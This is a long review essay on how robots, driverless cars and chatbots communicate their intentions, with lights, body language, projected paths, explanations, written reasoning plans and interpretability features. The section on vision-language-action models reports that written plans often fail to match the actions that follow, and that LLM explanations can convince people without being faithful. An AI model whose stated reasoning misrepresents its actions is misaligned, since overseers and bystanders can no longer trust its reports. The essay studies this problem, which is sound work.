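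Text and speech had a large advantage because they named the answer. When the robot's display read "TURNING LEFT", one of the options was "Turn Left", so viewers only had to match the words. The researchers also made the display large and easy to see in every clip. The result is good evidence that people believe a robot that announces its next move, but a busy person in a noisy room would probably do worse at identifying the move. The researchers based the body movements on general principles of animation and did not tune them to be as clear as possible.

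When Spot gave no signal, people were fairly confident in their predictions (about 4.7 out of 7) but nearly always wrong. Body language made them right about three times as often but slightly less confident (4.2). By contrast, showing forethought in the wheeled robot PR2 made people more confident but not significantly more accurate. Spot's result is better for safety, since a pedestrian who is unsure what a robot will do is likely to give it more room.

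Cohen and colleagues tested a four-legged robot, not a humanoid. A humanoid could point, or turn its chest before its feet, and people might find that easier to read than a four-legged robot's crouch. The 44% result is therefore a poor guide to how well human-like body language would work, although such body language would have to do much better than 44% to match a plain sentence.

People were no more accurate with two signals that agreed than with speech or text alone. The researchers also made some signals conflict, for example by having Spot lean left while text indicated a right turn. People's confidence fell more when the body contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. This could be a particular problem for humanoids, because designers can't switch off a robot's body as they can a light. If a humanoid announces a left turn while looking right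 to check for obstacles, it unintentionally gives people conflicting signals.

Daphne Karreman, who studied robot guides for her doctorate at the University of Twente, thinks a robot doesn't have to be humanoid if its signals are well designed. Neuroscience News' *Robots Don't Need to be Human Look Alikes* (2016) describes her work with FROG, a guide robot that visitors could meet in a palace in Seville. FROG had no arms, but it could direct people's attention with speech, a screen, lights and a small pointer on its head. Karreman points out that some human gestures, such as wide sweeps of the arm, don't suit robots. She adds that a robot can project pictures on a wall, which no human guide can do unaided.

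### Drawing the path in advance

A picture of a robot's planned movement can show a bystander how wide the robot will swing and whether its elbow will clear their head, which the words "Turning left" can't. Wang and colleagues report a study led by Rosen in which people did a task more accurately and quickly when they saw a robot arm's planned movement through a headset than when they used a conventional flat display. With a flat display, the viewer has to look away from the arm and then work out where each part of the picture belongs in the room.

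A projector can put a path on the floor, where everyone nearby can see it without a headset. For driverless cars, one Jaguar Land Rover concept projected lines on the road to show where the vehicle would turn, and a Mercedes-Benz concept car projected a pedestrian crossing. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on outward-facing signals for driverless vehicles, 37 of which deal with projection. It does not combine the results for any type of signal because the studies measured such different things, so it gives no figure for how much better people predict a vehicle's movements when they can see its path on the ground.

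Wang and colleagues propose replacing the headset with an overhead projector that draws the edges of the robot's view on the table. The same projector could also draw the arm's path. The best indirect evidence that projection would help is the success of Wang's blocks on the table, which also put the information where people needed it. Like any announcement, a projected path is reliable only while the plan stays the same. If a mobile robot changes its route when a child runs past, the projection has to change before the robot turns.

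### Eyes and lights on cars

Driverless cars are the largest non-human case. Someone waiting to cross a road can sometimes look for eye contact or a wave from the driver, but a driverless car may have nobody in the driver's seat. *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent Google applied for in December 2013, describes a car that detects a person about to cross, decides how to respond, and then informs the person with a sign, a light or a loudspeaker. Among publications on such signals, Tran and colleagues count 163 on lights, 153 on screens, 47 on human-like features such as eyes, and 44 on sound.

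People can usually tell what a car will do from its speed and distance. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is harder when the car starts to slow down, because it might be yielding, being cautious or unsure. The study tested a signal for that moment in virtual reality with 40 people, who took turns as a pedestrian, a cyclist and the driver of an ordinary car. A cyan band of light around the driverless car pulsed slowly when the car was going to yield. In all three roles, people felt safer with the light, trusted the cars more and found the situation less mentally demanding.

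The light in that experiment was always accurate, so people were right to trust it. The experiment can't show whether they would notice in time if a car with a pulsing light kept going. Other studies have measured behaviour as well as feelings, and *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) cites one in which pedestrians started crossing sooner when the car had a display.

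The University of Tokyo's *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (2022) describes how researchers fitted a golf cart with two large motorised eyes and covered the windscreen so that it seemed to have no driver. Nine men and nine women watched 360-degree videos of the cart approaching and had three seconds to decide whether to cross. The eyes looked at the participant when the cart was going to stop and looked away when it wasn't. With the eyes, the men crossed less often when it was dangerous, and the women waited less often when it was safe. The researchers hadn't expected a difference between the sexes, and with nine people in each group, it may not appear in a larger study.

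The golf cart's eyes signaled both that the cart had noticed the pedestrian and that it was going to stop. In the experiment the two always went together, because a member of the team controlled the eyes. But a real car can detect a pedestrian and keep driving because it has right of way. If its eyes turned to the pedestrian, they would correctly show that the car had detected them but dangerously mislead them about whether it would stop. The same could happen with a kitchen robot that looks at a person and then reaches across them anyway.

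Eyes may also add little to what a plain colour conveys. *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a test of a vehicle screen that showed either green and red or open and closed eyes. The proportions of pedestrians who walked or stopped did not differ significantly between the red screen and the closed eyes. People who looked at the screen were more likely to cross in front of the vehicle whatever it showed, so they may not have been following its message. They may have looked at the vehicle because they already meant to cross.

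### What driverless cars display now

Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reported that the industry had no standard for signals on self-driving cars and that Waymo had put no special ones on its cars. In 2020, Waymo added a dome of LEDs to the roof, at first to help passengers find the right car. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two later messages. Shifting grey and white rectangles mean that the car is yielding to pedestrians, and a yellow figure means that someone is crossing. The dome also shows other road users that a passenger is getting out (Waymo, 2023).

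The rectangles show what the car will do next, while the yellow figure shows something the car has perceived. A driver behind who can't see the pedestrian could use the figure to understand why the car has stopped. Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* (2024) calls the symbols easy to interpret but gives no data on how many pedestrians understand them.

Symbols for yielding also don't help when the car fails to yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. He would step out, look at the car and wait to see if it would stop. If the dome shows nothing, a pedestrian can't tell whether the car hasn't detected them, has detected them but won't stop, or hasn't decided yet.

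Other companies display less. Tran and colleagues report that Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators, while Baidu and Pony.ai in China rely mainly on how the car moves. Some earlier services displayed text, symbols and even emoji. Regulators have mostly dealt with the simpler message that a car is driving itself. Singapore, for example, requires a distinctive light to show this, but the light doesn't show what the car will do.

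### Whether pedestrians need a display

Some researchers think a car's movement is enough without a display. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites an argument by Moore and colleagues that removing the driver leaves no social gap for a display to fill. A car can also make its movement clearer, as a robot arm can. According to *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), people were comfortable and crossed quickly when a car slowed early and braked lightly. They found a car harder to understand when it yielded but kept creeping towards them.

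Experiments with hidden drivers support both sides. In one, described in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), most pedestrians decided whether to cross in front of an apparently driverless car based on its behaviour alone, although 80% of those interviewed had noticed the missing driver. In another, many pedestrians said they would not cross in front of such a car because nothing confirmed that it had seen them. These findings may be compatible, since pedestrians who say they need confirmation might still cross once the car has visibly stopped, even if they would have preferred to know sooner.

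Results also depend on the research method. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier review by Rouchitsas and Alm, which found that virtual reality experiments tend to give clear results in favour of displays, while tests with physical prototypes and hidden drivers give more mixed results. A simulated street is usually less busy, and a glowing band is easy to notice there. Tran and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask when displays help, whom they help and which kind works, rather than whether displays are necessary in general. They expect displays to matter most where the traffic rules are unclear, as in streets that cars and pedestrians share, and for children, older adults and people with disabilities.

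That seems right, and it also fits the evidence on robots. In the corridor experiment described earlier, people adjusted to the Stretch robot's path without any light or text. An announcement is more useful when the robot isn't moving, or when its movement is ambiguous, as it can be at a crowded shelf.

### The costs of explicit signals

Text works only for people who can read the language, which excludes young children and many tourists. It also has to be large. *Analytical Study on the Exposedness of Potential Positions for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2025) cites an experiment in which pedestrians became unwilling to cross when the car was 40 metres away. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover that distance in under three seconds. Someone with normal eyesight can only just make out letters about 6 cm high from 40 metres, so most people would have to decide whether to cross before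 they could read a sentence comfortably.

Speech avoids that problem but can be hard to hear over traffic, music and conversation, and several talking robots in one room would soon be hard to tolerate. It helps people who can't see a display. Waymo's cars also use sound, playing a melody so that passengers with low vision can find them.

A visual signal is useful only to people who can see it from where they are. The same study of display positions concludes from earlier work that a display's exact place on the car matters less than whether the observer can see it. Colley's team put the light band on all four sides of the car for this reason. Rain, fog and bright sun can still make the band hard to see. Cohen and colleagues count visibility as an advantage of body language, since people can see a robot's posture from many directions without any extra equipment.

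Displays become confusing when several machines signal to several people. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) warns that pedestrians usually assume a car's message is meant for them. If a car displayed "WALK" to one person, a second might step out in front of a different car that was not going to stop. Most reviews therefore recommend that a car display what it is doing, such as stopping, and let the pedestrian decide whether to cross. The same advice applies to a robot in a crowded kitchen.

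Headsets can place information exactly where people need it, but only for those wearing one. A factory could issue them to trained staff, but a shop can't expect its customers to wear them. The HoloLens 2 also has a horizontal field of view of only 43 degrees, narrower than that of Pepper's camera, so Wang and colleagues told participants to move along the table to see the whole of each indicator.

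Lights need no language, but their meaning is arbitrary, so people have to learn it. The history of road vehicles suggests that people can do this. Indicator lights began as optional additions to drivers' arm signals and gradually replaced those gestures as countries settled on standard colours and positions for the lights. But this depended on manufacturers using the same signal, and makers of household robots have no such agreement. A pulsing cyan band might mean that one company's robot is giving way and that another's is charging.

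## Explanations in words, on-screen faces and inspection of the model

A light or a stock phrase can only convey a message chosen in advance. If the kitchen robot stops without fetching the cup, there are too many possible reasons to give each one its own coloured light. The robot could instead explain itself in a sentence or two, as a human helper would. Software can produce such explanations for any machine, with or without a body, but the explanations may be wrong about the machine in ways that are hard to notice.

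### What a useful explanation contains

Suppose the robot has Pepper's narrow camera and the cup is 60 degrees to its left. It looks straight ahead, finds no cup and stops. Saying "I could not complete the task" would be true but would not help the person. A useful explanation covers the goal, what the robot perceived and what it believed as a result: "I was looking for the cup you asked for. I checked the counter in front of me and found a kettle but no cup. I have not checked further left." The person then knows that the robot understood the request and can tell it where to look.

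The belief is the hardest part for people to guess. A robot that had found the cup but calculated that it was out of reach would also have stopped, and pushing the cup closer would then help. If the software had detected the cup and the kettle as one object, the person would need to move the kettle.

*What's on Your Mind, NICO?* (Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar exchange with NICO, a child-sized humanoid. When a user asks for a lemon, the robot shows a surprised face, then explains that it can't identify the lemon. On request, it shows in a picture which objects it has recognised. The face quickly signals a problem, but only the words and the picture help the user find the cause.

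*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) represents the gap between the robot's goals and plans, P_R, and the user's picture of them, P_R^H, as a distance, |P_R − P_R^H|. A good explanation reduces this distance, so telling the user something they already know doesn't help. The person in the kitchen knows which cup they asked for, but not that the robot left part of the counter unchecked.

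*The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) reports that people attribute beliefs about others' beliefs to robots, although robots arguably act mainly on beliefs about the things around them. For example, a user might assume that the robot knows the user can see the cup and is refusing to fetch it. A list of the objects the robot recognises would not correct that mistake.

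In *Explanation through behavior*, Belkaid warns that a robot describing every processing step would overload its user, and proposes using gaze, gesture and posture because they demand less of the user. He adds that people sometimes misread these signals, so designers have to test whether they improve understanding.

The timing of people's questions is another difficulty. *Self-Explaining Social Robots* describes a trial in which a robot correctly answered 16 requests for an explanation. Nine of them came when it had no current action or strategy, so it replied that it was doing nothing or pursuing no goal. People are likely to question the kitchen robot just after it has stopped, so its software needs to keep a record of the last attempt.

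### Whether explanations improve prediction

Many studies measure how much people like an explanation. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants gave the best ratings to explanations that balanced detail with clarity. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* reports that explanations increased people's trust in a robot and their acceptance of it. Neither result shows that explanations helped people predict what the robot would do.

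Someone who correctly predicts that a robot will drop a bottle understands it well but has good reason not to trust it. Some researchers have nevertheless treated prediction as a form of trust. UCLA's *In Robots We Trust?* describes a 2019 experiment in which 150 students watched a robot open a medicine bottle, with different explanations for different groups, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. According to Cosmos' *How can we trust AI if we don't know what it's thinking*, the students also predicted how the robot would handle unfamiliar bottles, and the team used both measures to assess trust.

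Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, measured prediction and satisfaction separately. They showed 231 people short videos of a simulated car on a motorway and asked four times what it would do next. Participants then received the car's decision rules as a tree diagram, a paragraph, a simplified and indented text, or program code, and answered the same questions again. One of the measures combined accuracy with confidence:

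score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is confidence from 0.2 to 1, and each sum covers the four questions. Someone who was wrong about one question with a confidence of 0.8, then right with the same confidence, would gain 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6 points.

People given the tree answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people given the paragraph, and about 1.3 more than people given the simplified text. On the combined score, they scored 2.5 points higher than the simplified-text group. Yet participants rated the simplified text more useful than the tree. The tree's advantage in prediction was smaller among people with less computing experience, so the best format for an engineer may not suit a customer.

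Everyone in that study received some explanation, so the results show which format worked best but not how much people would have improved just by trying again. The explanations were also exactly true because the car followed the decision tree that participants saw, but a neural network has no such tree to show people.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem. They trained a decision tree to imitate an agent, took the branch that matched the agent's current choice, and had a language model turn that branch into prose. In a simulated rescue mission, 29 people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none, and about 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote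 from raw records of the agent's behaviour. If the two ratios can be combined, people predicted less accurately with the explanations from raw records than with none, although the researchers did not test this directly.

Participants liked the two kinds of explanation about equally, even though one helped them predict the agent's behavior far better. Some noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it anyway, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants couldn't reliably spot invented details in the explanations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent such errors and can't rely on users to catch them.

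In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), seeing sample paths also helped people predict a robot's behaviour more accurately, though they were no more certain overall. In the experiment described earlier, telling people about Pepper's abilities in a sentence or two had a weaker effect, perhaps because they had to work out how a general statement applied to the specific case.

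### Plans that a robot writes before it moves

Some vision-language-action models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, introduced in 2025, write out their reasoning before they act. When asked to sort laundry by colour, Gemini Robotics 1.5 first writes that white clothes go in one bin and other colours in another, then that it should pick up the red jumper, and then how to move the jumper closer for an easier grip.

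A written plan seems an ideal explanation. It is in plain language, it appears before the movement, and it comes from the same network as the movement. If z is the text, o the observation and A the movements, the model works in two stages:

π(A, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(A | z, o)

The weakness is that the movements in the last term depend on the observation as well as the text. The network can therefore produce a movement from the camera image alone, regardless of the text it has just generated.

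Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, give the quantity that training reduces in a typical model of this kind:

L = λ_reason L_reason + λ_act L_act

L_reason penalises text that differs from the example text, and L_act penalises movements that differ from the demonstrated ones. Neither term measures whether the movement carries out the plan. In the simulated tests, the written plans were 100% accurate on familiar tasks, and most failures happened because the arm didn't do what the plan described. For example, the arm might grasp the cream cheese after the model had written that it would pick up the soup.

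The team reduced such failures by generating ten possible movements, simulating each one, and having a second model choose one whose outcome matched the plan. This makes the plan a better guide to what will happen, but the method needs a good simulation of the kitchen.

A plan can also match the movement without having caused it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning faithful only if it reflects how the model chose its action. Suppose a car's software writes that the car is changing lanes because a fallen tree is in the way. If the explanation is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the scene.

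*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests this by making the model act after only some of its written reasoning steps and measuring how far the movement differs from the one it makes after all of them. A large difference shows that the later text has some influence on the movement, but not that the robot does what the text describes.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared words with movements more directly. They studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated arm, and picked out every passage in its text that announced a grasp or release. The arm's fingers then moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and didn't move detectably in 76.1%. When the text announced a release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened, so a person relying on the text to know when to take an object would usually have been misled.

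Some of the cases without movement may be harmless. The model might write "pick up the cup" while the arm is still on its way to the cup, or when the hand has already closed around it. So Karnik and colleagues also replaced the text and watched what the robot did in the same 100 simulated tasks.

| Text given to the network | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86 |
| Correct reasoning | 89 |
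| Its own reasoning with the action reversed | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| No text | 91 |

None of the differences from the model's own reasoning was statistically significant, though the test was too small to rule out an effect of about ten percentage points. The text had some influence, because the gripper commands changed in 19% to 27% of the edited passages. But the changes had no clear relation to the new words' meaning, so reading the plan would have been a poor way to predict the arm's movements.

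The same researchers got a better result with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, the model wrote that the car should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the arrow for its lane was yellow. When the researchers replaced this with text that mentioned the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop. They then built a monitor that detected and corrected faulty reasoning as the model wrote it. With the monitor, collisions across 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 46 to 32.

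Even in driving, the match between a model's explanation and its plan is far from complete. Foutter and colleagues had another AI model check whether each step in a driving model's response followed from the one before, from the description of the road to the planned path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, between 25% and 61% of responses passed every check, depending on how they had trained the driving model. In one failure, the model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up.

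Training the model to be consistent produced the 61%, but passing these checks doesn't prove that the text caused the action. The researchers also added hazards to 66 scenes and counted how often both the reasoning and the path responded properly. The consistently trained model managed this in 7.6% of them (about five scenes) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (about three).

People can't tell from a fluent plan whether their robot behaves more like Alpamayo or DeepThinkVLA. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that explanations from language models can be convincing even when they don't reflect the system's internal reasoning. Manufacturers would have to measure how closely each model's explanations match its reasoning, and do so again after each update.

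### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also examine the network itself. As a vision-language-action model processes a scene, it represents each image patch and word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers try to break each activation, x, into a few meaningful parts:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature, a pattern that recurs across many activations, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. One feature might be active when a cup is in view, and another when the gripper is open. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns these features. It keeps most z values at zero so that only a few features describe any one activation.

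A feature that becomes active whenever a cup is present might still have no effect on the robot's behaviour. To find out, researchers change the feature's strength and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes earlier work that altered a robot's speed and height this way. Other researchers have read spatial relations between objects from a model's activations, which shows that the activations contain this information but not that the robot uses it.

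*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports more precise control. The researchers gave each feature three dimensions instead of one, so that a single feature could represent something such as the hand's position. They trained the method on about 52 million activations from 45,344 recorded robot episodes. They found features including ones for markers, containers, parts of the robot's arm and the opening of its gripper.

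They then told a robot to put one object in a basket and edited the features for that object's name. After they changed an average of 2.3 features, the robot went for a different object that they had chosen in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. With features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, it went for the chosen object in 53 trials and put it in the basket in 45. The instruction still named the original object, and the researchers randomized the positions of the objects and basket in each trial, so the edits must have caused the switch.

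Changing the object's name in an early layer of the network affected which object the robot looked for, changing image patches in a middle layer affected where it located each object, and changing a late layer affected the position it reached for. If the kitchen robot reached for the kettle instead of the cup, an engineer might use this method to find out whether the error lay in interpreting the word, locating the cup or aiming the reach. However, the 60 trials used only three pairs of objects, such as an apple and a banana, and the researchers had searched for suitable features beforehand, which made the task easier than diagnosing an unexpected failure in someone's home.

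The researchers also found a feature that was active when a robot recovered from a failed grasp. They traced it to particular passages in the training data, which made up 1.38% of the total, and retrained the model so that it did not learn from them. When someone closed the gripper before a grasp, the retrained model took much longer to reopen it than the original had. The paper's table gives an increase from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds, while its text gives 1.9 to 14.3. On ordinary tasks, the retrained robot succeeded every time.

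These methods require access to the network, a large set of recordings and someone who can interpret the results. Mazzola and colleagues think they are often too technical for users, and a passer-by who meets a robot in a shop has no access to them. Engineers could use them to check a robot before its release, or to make simpler signals more accurate. For instance, a robot could project an outline around a cup only when the features that guide its arm also represent a cup there.

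### Software without a body

A chatbot or a program that books travel has no arm for people to watch, so its designers have to decide whether to give it a face. At two conferences in 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated the future of interfaces, including how such software should work. The magazine *interactions* published their exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*.

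Shneiderman argued for visible controls. In his group's FilmFinder, films appeared as dots on a chart, and users moved sliders to narrow the selection by length or year. Each change took effect immediately and was easy to reverse, so users could see what the program was doing and remained responsible for the result. He thought software acting on its own would weaken users' sense of control, and he had long criticised human-like interfaces.

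Maes replied that people had too many tasks and too much information to control everything by hand. She proposed agents that learn a user's habits and act for them. Letizia, an agent from her laboratory, explored links from the web page a person was reading and recommended those likely to interest them. Maes agreed that users need to understand and control their agents, and said an agent doesn't need a human-like character.

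The two positions are therefore easier to combine than the debate's title suggests. A present-day assistant that answers email on its own is an agent in Maes's sense, but its designers could still show the user a list of the messages it is about to send, with a button to stop each one. This would address much of Shneiderman's concern. The list would help the user predict what the assistant will do next, and a smiling face beside it would not add any information about that.

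A face can still affect how much people trust a system. *"Let Me Explain!"* (Weitz et al., 2021) tested a program that recognised spoken keywords and displayed which parts of the sound had influenced its answer. Some participants saw only these displays, while others also received comments through text, a voice, or a virtual woman who spoke. Trust, measured by questionnaire, tended to rise as the presentation became more human-like and was highest with the virtual woman. The study did not report that she made people better at predicting the program's mistakes, so it is evidence that the face raised trust but not that it improved understanding.

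A voice may have a similar effect without a face. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 people answers from what appeared to be a language model. People who both heard and read the answers found the system more human-like and rated its information as more accurate, although the voice was no evidence of accuracy.

A physical robot doesn't always have more influence than a screen. *Let people fail!* (2024) compared help from a computer with help from a robot as people learned to manage a simulated nuclear power plant. The software selected explanations either by what mattered most to its own decision or by contrast with what the participant had planned to do. The selection method affected people's behaviour when the computer gave the explanations, but not when the robot did.

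Language models can also seem human through text alone, so removing an avatar would not stop people from seeing a chatbot as human-like. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy and using "I", and checked the results in a study with 1,101 people. Most of the behaviours first appeared after several exchanges, so a study that shows each person a single reply would miss much of the effect.

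A fairer test of an avatar would measure how well people can predict the model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants see a model's answer to one question and guess its answer to a related one, first without an explanation and then with one. They are asked to guess what the model will answer, even if they think that answer is wrong. An experimenter could adapt this method by presenting the same explanations as plain text and through an avatar, then comparing people's guesses and their confidence in them.

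The law so far deals mainly with whether people know they are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. A user who reads such a notice learns that they are talking to a machine, but not whether the avatar that seems to be looking at them is receiving any picture from their camera.
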